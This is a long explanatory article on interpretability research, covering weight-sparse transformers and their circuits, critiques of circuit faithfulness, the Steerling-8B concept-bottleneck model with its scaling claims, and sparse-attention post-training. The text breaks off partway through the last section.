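In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the project, explains why the team focused on weight sparsity. Activation sparsity means each feature is only occasionally active, as in the Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues built to test interpretability tools. Rarely active features can still connect to thousands of others. If one treats the model's own neurons and hidden-state entries as its features, setting most weights to zero guarantees that most connections between them don't exist. It also prevents interference weights, which are useless connections that can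 mislead someone reading an ordinary network.

### From a model to a circuit

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses the next token in a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to end a list with one square bracket or two.

They then searched for the circuit behind each task. A circuit's nodes are neurons, single numbers in an attention head's query, key or value, and places where a layer reads or writes one entry of the hidden state. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes. A program learns which nodes to keep by minimizing:

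*task loss + λ × number of nodes kept*

The program replaces every other node with its average activation on the training data. It keeps the same nodes for every prompt and position, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. An attribution graph, by contrast, describes a single prompt. A final search finds the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of about 86 percent would have that loss (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

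The sparse models' circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) cites that figure but shows why edge counts can be misleading. If 10 nodes in a dense model each feed into the same 10 others, the circuit has 100 edges. In a sparse model, the same 20 nodes might have only 10 edges, but there are still 20 nodes to understand.

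Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from a trained image-recognition transformer, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognizing particular kinds of object had about a third as many weights after 70 percent pruning and a ninth as many after 90 percent. But they included slightly more of the model's nodes, on average 15.0 percent before pruning and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more afterward.

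Training a model to be sparse from the start seems to work better. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small language models with OpenAI's method and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

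### How a model closes a string

In Python, a string that begins with a single quotation mark has to end with one, and a string that begins with a double mark has to end with a double mark. One of OpenAI's models handles this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI explains it in four steps:

1. One entry of the hidden state records an opening single mark, and another records an opening double mark.
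2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these entries. One detects a mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore finds the opening mark, ignores the text after it, and copies its type to the final position.
4. A positive value there raises the score for a double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single mark.

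As an example with invented numbers, suppose the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at the four other positions, and the query at the final position is 5. The matches are then 5 at the mark and 0 elsewhere, so the mark receives e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 4) ≈ 97 percent of the attention. The mark's value is −1 if it is single and +1 if it is double, so the head writes about −0.97 or +0.97 respectively.

The circuit still does the task when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete these few edges. The explanation treats the query as a constant, which is nearly true. When the researchers held the query constant on all kinds of code, the model's loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output.

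The number the head writes also has a clear meaning outside the task. In ordinary code, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this node because it was especially clear, and they say others are less so.

### Predicting mistakes from the bracket circuit

The circuit for choosing between one closing bracket and two is harder to follow. Its main part has six channels, with 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. The researchers' description leaves out another 59 nodes with 1,217 edges.

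In the main part of the circuit, an attention head in layer 2 averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and writes the result into one entry of the hidden state. A high value means that the current position is inside a nested list, and a later head uses this value to choose two brackets.

An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15 and one otherwise. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model wrongly writes one. The model can make the opposite mistake if a comment before a simple list contains an extra open bracket, which raises the average from 0.1 to 0.2.

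The researchers tested both predictions on the full model, not just on the circuit. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a simple list with two brackets, and long nested lists made it write only one. The second mistake became more likely as the value in that entry of the hidden state fell. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may count brackets the same way, although the shared mistake doesn't prove it.

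This is stronger evidence than a readable diagram, because the researchers used the circuit to predict behaviour they hadn't used to find it. They could only partly explain how the model does other tasks. In one, the model tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the variable. When the name appears again, a later head matches it and copies the type forward. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily understand them without examples chosen for that task. OpenAI says large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

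### Circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can be small and readable without matching what the full model does. Drori found several examples in two-layer models trained on simple stories.

Drori looked for a circuit that completes "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". A model has no reason to learn this rule, but the pruning program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The program can apparently create a behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove.

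Pruning can also change what the remaining parts do. In a circuit for choosing pronouns, one attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over the sentence after pruning. In another circuit, a node was active for male names before pruning and for female names afterward.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could succeed on these by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was also right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Of Drori's 100 searches, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those produced circuits that used the second name and failed when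 the genders matched.

One cause is normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each part of a layer uses it. Removing nodes shrinks the hidden state, so normalization amplifies what is left, and a few nodes can then have the effect of many. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger. Zhang limited this amplification in image models because, without a limit, the pruned models' circuits looked smaller than they were.

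Drori set removed nodes to zero, an important difference from OpenAI's method, which set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. Drori blames the pruning program for the false circuits and draws no conclusion about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. OpenAI's bracket circuit is less vulnerable to this criticism because predictions based on it held in the full model, but most of the 20 tasks have no test that demanding. One reader suggested letting an adversary choose which unwanted nodes to remove, much as adversarial parameter decomposition does with pieces of weights.

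### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's usual text. They used neither tasks nor pruning.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 rules, each written as a short Python function. For each rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. If *L*₀ is the original loss and *L*₁ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, the two scores are:

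*recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − L₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀)*

*inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule doesn't apply − L₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀)*

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Keeping it only where the rule applies gives 2.0001, and keeping it only elsewhere gives 2.0009. Recovery is 0.9 and inverse is 0.1, so the rule identifies nearly all the places where the weight is useful. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and inverse is at most 0.25. It also can't apply to more than half of all positions, since a rule that applied everywhere would have perfect recovery without explaining anything.

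A rule may fit the text that inspired it by accident, so the researchers tested each one again on ten new samples. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score on these passed reliably. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed each test:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed robustly on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
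| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same text. Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text, which widened the gap. The four models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules.

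The exact percentages are less reliable. In tests with a looser standard, changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the percentages by up to 30 percentage points. The rules also use only nearby tokens, so they can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". A weight that depends on such an idea fails the test even if its role is clear. A rule that correctly identifies when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

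The weights that passed show details that a neuron's label would leave out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Another weight elsewhere in the model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation, since a weight of zero does nothing. This is true, but about 99 percent of the weights in OpenAI's model are zero, so the explained share would be about 99 percent even if nobody could explain any of the others. Counting only the nonzero weights is more informative, and at least 85 percent of those still have no reliable description.

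### Why sparse weights cost so much

OpenAI's researchers estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, so weight-sparse models would trail them by about three to four years.

Much of the inefficiency comes from multiplying by zero. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in special units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the processor. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,700 zeros. The processor can skip the zeros only by using its slower units, and it then has to collect the nonzero weights from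 scattered places in memory.

Skipping zeros is even harder during training. The program has to calculate updates for the weights at zero, because any of them may become nonzero again. The standard optimizer also stores running averages for every weight. Many neurons stop responding to any input during training, which wastes more computation.

Better software could reduce some of these inefficiencies. The researchers also tried a regular pattern that current chips support, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This can at most double the speed, and the actual gain was usually smaller. A special chip wouldn't remove the inefficiency either, because it would need extra wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, leaving less room for the arithmetic units. The researchers therefore think that models with irregularly scattered weights can never run as efficiently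 as dense ones. This fits the prediction that designs which abandon dense arithmetic will have the largest compute multipliers.

Making the whole model larger improved capability and readability together, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed that limit a year later, in November 2026. Training for longer reduced the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

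Leo Gao (2025), in a forum post with the same title as the paper, doubts that anyone will ever use this method to train frontier models directly. The team mainly hopes to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use it to learn how larger models work.

There may be enough computation for that. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training in 2026 would use about 15,600 times as much computation as in 2020 (5⁶). A sparse model that needed 1,000 times as much as GPT-3 would then need about a sixteenth as much as a frontier model. This assumes that the multiplier stays the same at a much larger scale and that researchers find a way to keep the circuits readable.

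### Making only part of the model sparse

A designer could reduce the drawbacks of sparsity by leaving some parts dense. OpenAI's models include one dense part, a table that scores every possible next token based only on the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to read because it only records how readily one token follows another. The table lowers the loss and leaves the sparse layers free to learn less obvious patterns.

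Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim credit Drori with a larger hybrid that joins a sparse core to a dense output head, the part that turns the final hidden state into scores for tokens. They say it loses less capability than a fully sparse model. But Drori's own account describes sparse models trained alongside a separate dense model, with connections between the two that Drori never used in the experiments. It doesn't mention a dense output head. The hybrid is a sensible idea, but their claim is weak evidence that it works. A dense output head would also be harder to read than OpenAI's table, because someone would first have to work out what each hidden-state entry means to interpret the weights applied to it.

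### Bridges to ordinary models

Leo Gao calls the need to pretrain a new model a downside of the method, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean. A sparse model's circuits also explain only that model, so to learn about an existing dense model, OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse one to imitate its computation layer by layer. They connected matching layers of the two models with small translators called bridges. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's form, and the other half converts it back.

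Training adds three penalties to the sparse model's ordinary loss:

*total = pretraining loss + translation error + dense-to-sparse error + sparse-to-dense error*

The translation error measures how far each converted hidden state is from the other model's real one. For the dense-to-sparse error, the dense model processes a text up to some layer, a bridge converts its hidden state, and the sparse model finishes the job. The penalty is the difference between that prediction and the dense model's own. The last penalty does the same in the other direction. Together they encourage the two models to do similar work at each layer, where a penalty on the final output alone would allow them to reach the same answer in different ways. (Methods that add sparse attention to a trained model change the model itself, but bridges leave the dense model as it was.)

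The researchers tested the bridges on four-layer models. In one experiment, they found an entry in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a string that began with a double mark and calculated how the entry would differ if the mark were single. They then used the bridge to translate that difference into a change in the dense model's hidden state, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

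The other experiment used an entry that identifies lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while". Python requires a colon at the end of these lines. The dense model was about to start a new line after "return True". When the researchers changed its hidden state as if the line were "while True", the probability of a colon rose, though less sharply than in the first experiment.

These results show that a feature found in the sparse model can correspond to a direction the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes the feature with the same circuit. The researchers chose both entries by hand, for two simple tasks, and described the work as preliminary. Since a linear probe could find a direction for quotation marks with far less effort, bridges would have to reveal how the dense model computes the feature to be worth the extra effort.

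OpenAI's researchers propose training a bridged sparse model only on text related to one kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals, instead of on the full range of text used to train a frontier model. The sparse model could then be much smaller and take less compute to train, but its circuits might miss deception in situations that the chosen text doesn't include.

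## Steerling-8B: a language model trained with named concepts

Researchers have to work out what the parts of OpenAI's sparse models do before they can name them. Other designers start with a list of concepts that people already understand and train the model to compute its output from them. Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, does this with more than 33,000 named concepts. It keeps the dense arithmetic of an ordinary transformer, so it should avoid most of the penalty of sparse weights. Guide Labs says the remaining penalty is small and doesn't grow with the model, but its experiments don't show this conclusively.

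### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Steerling is a kind of concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer from named concepts. Gao and colleagues trace the idea to work by Koh and colleagues in 2020. Designers of such a model need examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answers. If the model combines its concepts in a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each one contributed to the answer.

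Besides reducing accuracy, a bottleneck can allow leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a model sets "sports" to 0.9 for articles about male athletes and 0.8 for articles about female ones. The model can use that difference to produce its answer, but a person reading the value learns only that the article is about sports. The explanation then misrepresents what the value means, even though it correctly reports how much the value affected the answer.

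Researchers had tried related ideas in language models before Steerling. CB-LLM, by Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2025), combines named concepts with a side channel that is trained not to contain information about those concepts. Its concept lists are short and each specific to one task. The list for sorting news articles includes world, sport, business and technology.

Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, have no named concepts. Each word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, which are lists of numbers for its different meanings. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words in the text:

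*prediction = output matrix × Σ weight × sense vector*

The sense vectors stay the same in every text, so a person can study them one at a time. But an ordinary transformer computes the weight of each sense, and a person can't easily see why one sense gets more weight than another.

### Labelling the training text

A concept bottleneck for general language needs a much longer list, and examples of every concept on it. Guide Labs found no suitable list, so it built a system called Atlas to make one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the process:

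1. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model from the company Mistral gave each passage 10 to 15 tags, producing about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong in the same one. The program discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't fit together.
3. The Mistral model wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, and another program merged near-duplicates. With a few labels for tone and other special topics, the final list has 33,732 concepts.
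4. Guide Labs trained a smaller network to assign these concepts to passages, then ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

By a rough count, the last step used a little over 2 percent as much computation as training Steerling-8B.

The labels are noisy. Guide Labs had a language model rate how well they fit, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage). The final network's labels averaged 2.94, just below 3 ("moderately present"). Guide Labs counts any score of at least 2 as a success, though 2 means only a weak or passing connection. The model that rated the labels was the same Mistral model that had written the tags and names. People who rated a sample of 50 passages gave slightly higher scores than the model did, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

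Guide Labs also tested whether the names make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words unusually common in passages labeled with that concept. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name and rated whether the words formed a recognizable concept. They recognized a concept in 55 percent of responses, were unsure in 27 percent and found the words incoherent in 17 percent.

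Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't accepting every plausible phrase. The ratings are good evidence that most of the names suit the labelled text, but they aren't evidence about Steerling, because the words came from the labelled passages, not the model.

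### How the concepts enter the computation

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting only the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts blank, and the model first fills in the positions where it is most confident. Guide Labs has also added concepts to models that predict the next token, so the design doesn't depend on diffusion.

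An ordinary model calculates its scores directly from the last layer's hidden state, *h*. Steerling first splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, comes from the named concepts. A small network uses *h* to compute an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept. The model multiplies each activation by the concept's direction, a learned list of numbers, and adds up the results. The second part, *u*, is computed the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meanings the model learns on its own during training. The residual, *ε*, is *h* minus the other two parts.

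Each possible word *y* has its own list of numbers in the output matrix, *W*ᵧ. Its score is the dot product of that list with *h*, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Because this is a sum, it splits exactly:

*score of y* = *k* · *W*ᵧ + *u* · *W*ᵧ + *ε* · *W*ᵧ

Suppose the text is "The striker scored a late" and the hidden state is (2.2, 1.0). The list for "goal" is (1, 2) and the list for "winner" is (1, 1). With invented activations and directions, the scores split as follows:

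| Part | Added to the hidden state | Score for "goal" | Score for "winner" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Football": 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| "News report": 0.1 × (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| An unnamed concept: 0.5 × (0.4, 1) | (0.2, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | (2.2, 1.0) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The model assigns "goal" about 2.7 times the probability of "winner" (e¹). "Football" contributes most to the score for "goal", but it contributes just as much to "winner", so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It may still have made both words more likely than a word like "payment". A list of the concepts that contributed most to one word can therefore be misleading unless the reader compares it with the lists for alternative words.

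The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so checking a score means reading up to 160 terms, plus the residual.

### What Guide Labs means by inherently interpretable

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
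- **Agreement:** The explanation predicts how much a score will change when someone edits a variable or an input, to within a tolerance *ξ*.
- **Validity:** The edits resemble situations the model met in training.
- **Interpretation:** The description of each variable is accurate.
- **Coverage:** The variables account for at least a fraction *ζ* of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

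This is stricter than Gao and colleagues' test, which requires only that editing the readable parts changes the output. A leaky concept can pass their test but fails on interpretation. However, the definition doesn't set the thresholds *ξ* and *ζ*, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on the values someone chooses.

The definition also covers only particular explanations. Guide Labs writes, "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The sum in the pneumonia model starts from facts such as a patient's age, while Steerling's starts from activations computed by 32 ordinary transformer layers. Steerling's sum shows how an activation of 0.9 for "football" affected the score, but not how the layers computed that 0.9.

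Guide Labs offers two other kinds of explanation that partly fill this gap. One estimates how much each word of the input mattered by gradually changing it from a blank to the real word and adding up the effect on the score. This suits Steerling because it was trained to fill in blanks, whereas an ordinary model isn't trained with a way to represent a missing word. But Steerling's training includes only blanks and real words, not the mixtures in between. The other finds training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs says that this measures similarity and doesn't show that those passages caused the output.

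### Whether the named concepts drive the output

The sum is exact partly because of the residual. If someone replaced every concept's direction with random numbers, the residual would absorb the difference and the model would write the same text. A researcher could get an equally exact sum from an ordinary model by attaching a sparse autoencoder and adding back its error. So the exactness doesn't show that Steerling relies on its concepts. If it does rely on them, that is because of how Guide Labs trained it.

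The training program minimizes a sum of four losses:

*total = word loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss*

The word loss measures how well the model fills in hidden tokens. The concept loss compares its activations with the Atlas labels. Since a label applies to a whole passage, the program first calculates the chance that the concept appears at least once among the hidden tokens:

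*chance for the passage = 1 − Π (1 − activation at each token)*

With activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.84, so the model can satisfy a label by detecting the concept at a single token. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply whatever the correct named concepts leave out. The independence loss discourages them from repeating what the named concepts contain, although it penalizes only linear relationships.

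The program also randomly switches off 10 percent of the residual at first and 30 percent later, so that the model doesn't depend on it too much. To limit leakage, it often replaces the model's activations with the correct labels. In a trial where Guide Labs phased out these replacements early, the model wrote just as well, but the words each concept promoted fitted its name much less closely, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. For Steerling, Guide Labs kept half of the replacements until the last stage of training, and the final score was 3.77.

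That score doesn't rule out leakage, because it measures a concept's direction and not its activation. A direct test would be to check, using only articles about sports, whether the "sports" activation predicts something else, such as the athlete's gender. Subtracting a direction can also affect unrelated words. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Guide Labs now subtracts only from the words that a concept promotes.

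To measure how much of the output comes from concepts, Guide Labs uses what it calls concept contribution:

*(|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)*

For "goal" in the example, this is (2.2 + 1.2) ÷ 4.2, or 81 percent. The named concepts alone supply 52 percent. If they supplied 0.2 points and the unnamed concept 3.2, the measure would still be 81 percent. Steerling's concept contribution is 87.6 percent, but that figure doesn't show how much comes from named concepts.

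People can sometimes name the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. As with an autoencoder's features, interpreting these concepts is a retrofit, and a label may be convincing but wrong.

Guide Labs has published conflicting evidence about the residual. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported that an earlier design without one almost matched ordinary models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the finished model, reported that removing its residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the later technical report says that models trained without a residual were clearly worse. They scored about 31 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing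 sensible endings for sentences, compared with 36 percent for models that had one. A residual may help a model learn even if the finished model can mostly do without it, but that wouldn't explain why the earlier design did so well.

Outside assessments are scarce. A forum post headed *Steerling-8B* compares the design to an ordinary diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output. The post's author worries that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Part of this objection can be answered from the arithmetic, because changing an activation while holding the residual fixed changes the scores. But the model's layers could still make a decision in some other way and activate a suitable concept alongside it.

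Steering is a more demanding test. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. After the main stage of training, steered text expressed the concept slightly better than text produced by asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but its quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Less common concepts were especially hard to steer, and roughly a third never activated however strongly Guide Labs pushed them.

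Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to these changes, and the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Their harmonic mean is 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 for prompting the earlier version. A person can calculate exactly what a concept does to the final score, but the rest of the network didn't use the concept's direction reliably until Guide Labs trained it to.

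### The claim of a small, fixed cost

To measure what the concepts cost, Guide Labs trained four families of models: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. For each of four computing budgets per family, it trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. It then fitted a curve to the results:

*lowest loss* = *a* × *C*^*α*

*C* is the amount of computation, and a more negative *α* means that the loss falls faster as computation grows. A second fit estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives both results with 90 percent intervals:

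| Family | Exponent *α* | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Guide Labs wrote in its June 2026 summary, also called *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, that models with concepts have "the same slope and a small constant gap". But the fitted slopes differ, and their intervals don't overlap within each pair. With ten times as much computation, the loss falls by 11.5 percent in ordinary diffusion models and by 15.3 percent in those with concepts. If both trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

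That is hard to believe, because an ordinary model could learn the same hidden states without the extra losses. Guide Labs has a better explanation, which is that the smallest models use too much of their capacity on the concept module (the part that splits the hidden state). The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters when the rest of the model has only 10 million, but about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This raises the smallest models' loss and makes the curve look steeper than it would be among large models. The distortion could make the gap in loss appear to shrink even if it is actually growing, so these exponents can't establish that the gap is fixed.

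The computation budgets Guide Labs lists for the fits span only a factor of 17 for ordinary models and 31 for models with concepts, although it describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these budgets, and Guide Labs didn't train an ordinary model of that size for comparison.

The most useful figure would be the difference in loss at equal computation, which converts directly into a compute multiplier. Guide Labs shows this difference in charts and describes it as small, and Ismail and colleagues call it "modest", but the technical report doesn't state it as a number. If a model's loss is a fraction *r* higher than an ordinary next-token model's, the multiplier is:

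*multiplier* = (1 + *r*)^(1 ÷ 0.060)

If the loss is 1 percent higher, the multiplier is about 1.2. It rises to 2.3 at 5 percent and 4.9 at 10 percent. All three are far below the 100 to 1,000 of OpenAI's sparse models, but which one is right would matter a great deal to a developer.

By Guide Labs' formula, the concept module accounts for about 3 percent of the computation per token in Steerling-8B, and the share would shrink in a larger model with the same concepts. This supports the prediction that designs that keep dense arithmetic have smaller multipliers. The estimate assumes that the list of concepts doesn't grow, however, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions. Stored as they are now, a million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole of Steerling-8B. The compressed form that Guide Labs uses for unnamed concepts would reduce this to about half a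 billion, but in a trial that compression made the model rely more on its residual.

Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improves with scale. Larger models detected concepts more accurately, kept named and unnamed concepts more separate, relied less on the residual, and had concept directions that fitted their names better. The trend is encouraging, but some of the measures are weak. Steerling's concept loss of 0.002, for example, is easy to achieve because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also have a loss of about 0.002. The AUC of 96.2 percent that Guide Labs reported when it released the model is better evidence that Steerling can detect concepts.

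Guide Labs used small models to forecast Steerling-8B's performance, with mixed success. It predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Lowering an ordinary diffusion model's loss by that much takes about twice the computation. On the separation of named from unnamed concepts, where lower is better, Steerling-8B scored 1.55. A forecast based on computation alone was 2.16, and Guide Labs presents the result as better than expected. But the result was worse than a second forecast of 0.62, which used the model's size and amount of training data and had fitted the small models more closely.

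### Benchmarks against ordinary models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Training computation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
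| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

The other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 10 percent behind models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap varies widely by model. Steerling beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, is ten points ahead with only about twice the computation. The gap is wider after further training to follow instructions. On a different set of six tests, Steerling averaged 33.6 and five of these models averaged 45.4.

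The scores can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models learned from different text and Guide Labs made mistakes unrelated to interpretability. It hid too many tokens late in training, which left the model with little context to learn from, and it included too little mathematics and code in the training text. Correcting these problems in a final stage with 150 billion tokens raised Steerling's score on grade-school mathematics from 14 to 44 percent, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 30 to 46 percent. A developer who avoided these mistakes from the start might do better with the same design.

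Developers currently have to train a model like Steerling from scratch. Guide Labs thinks its method could also work for further training of an existing model, but with weaker guarantees, because pretraining has already shaped the model's internal representations. The company has released Steerling's weights, so outsiders can edit the concepts and check the effects. But its software package didn't include the training code when the weights came out, which makes the scaling study harder to repeat. The clearest test of how much the design reduces performance would be to compare Steerling with an ordinary diffusion model of the same size, trained on the same text in the same way. Steerling's main training run took 320 A100 processors about 21 days, and the ordinary model would need nearly as much computing.

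## Converting an existing model into a more readable one

Converting a trained model can take far less computation than building a readable model like Steerling-8B from scratch. One conversion ran for two weeks on a single processor and removed more than 99 percent of the attention links in a seven-billion-parameter model, while barely raising its average loss. But a conversion changes the model, so researchers have to check that the new version still behaves like the old one. So far, they have checked this much less strictly than programmers check refactored code.

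### A gate on every attention link

An ordinary attention head gives some of its attention to every earlier position, because the formula that turns matches into proportions never produces exactly zero. To find out where a head got its information, a researcher may have to consider every earlier token. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each link a gate that is either open or shut. The head's existing query at position *i* and key at position *j* determine how likely the gate is to be open:

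*chance of an open gate* = *σ*(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. A match of 4 gives a 98 percent chance of an open gate, and a match of −4 gives 2 percent. During training, the program draws *a*ᵢⱼ at random with that probability, as 1 for open or 0 for shut, and computes:

*head output at i* = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ × *proportion*ᵢⱼ × *value*ⱼ

Suppose the head that completes "Aunt Sally" gives 90 percent of its attention to "Sally" and spreads the rest over other tokens. If only the gate to "Sally" is open, the head adds only 0.9 times the value for "Sally". The formula doesn't rescale the remaining proportions, so a head with all its gates shut adds nothing.

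The gates need no new weights, so the program can load the original model's weights unchanged. At first, some gates shut at random and disrupt the model, but it recovers after a few training steps.

### Removing links until the loss reaches a limit

The training program tries to shut as many gates as it can without raising the loss above a target, *τ*:

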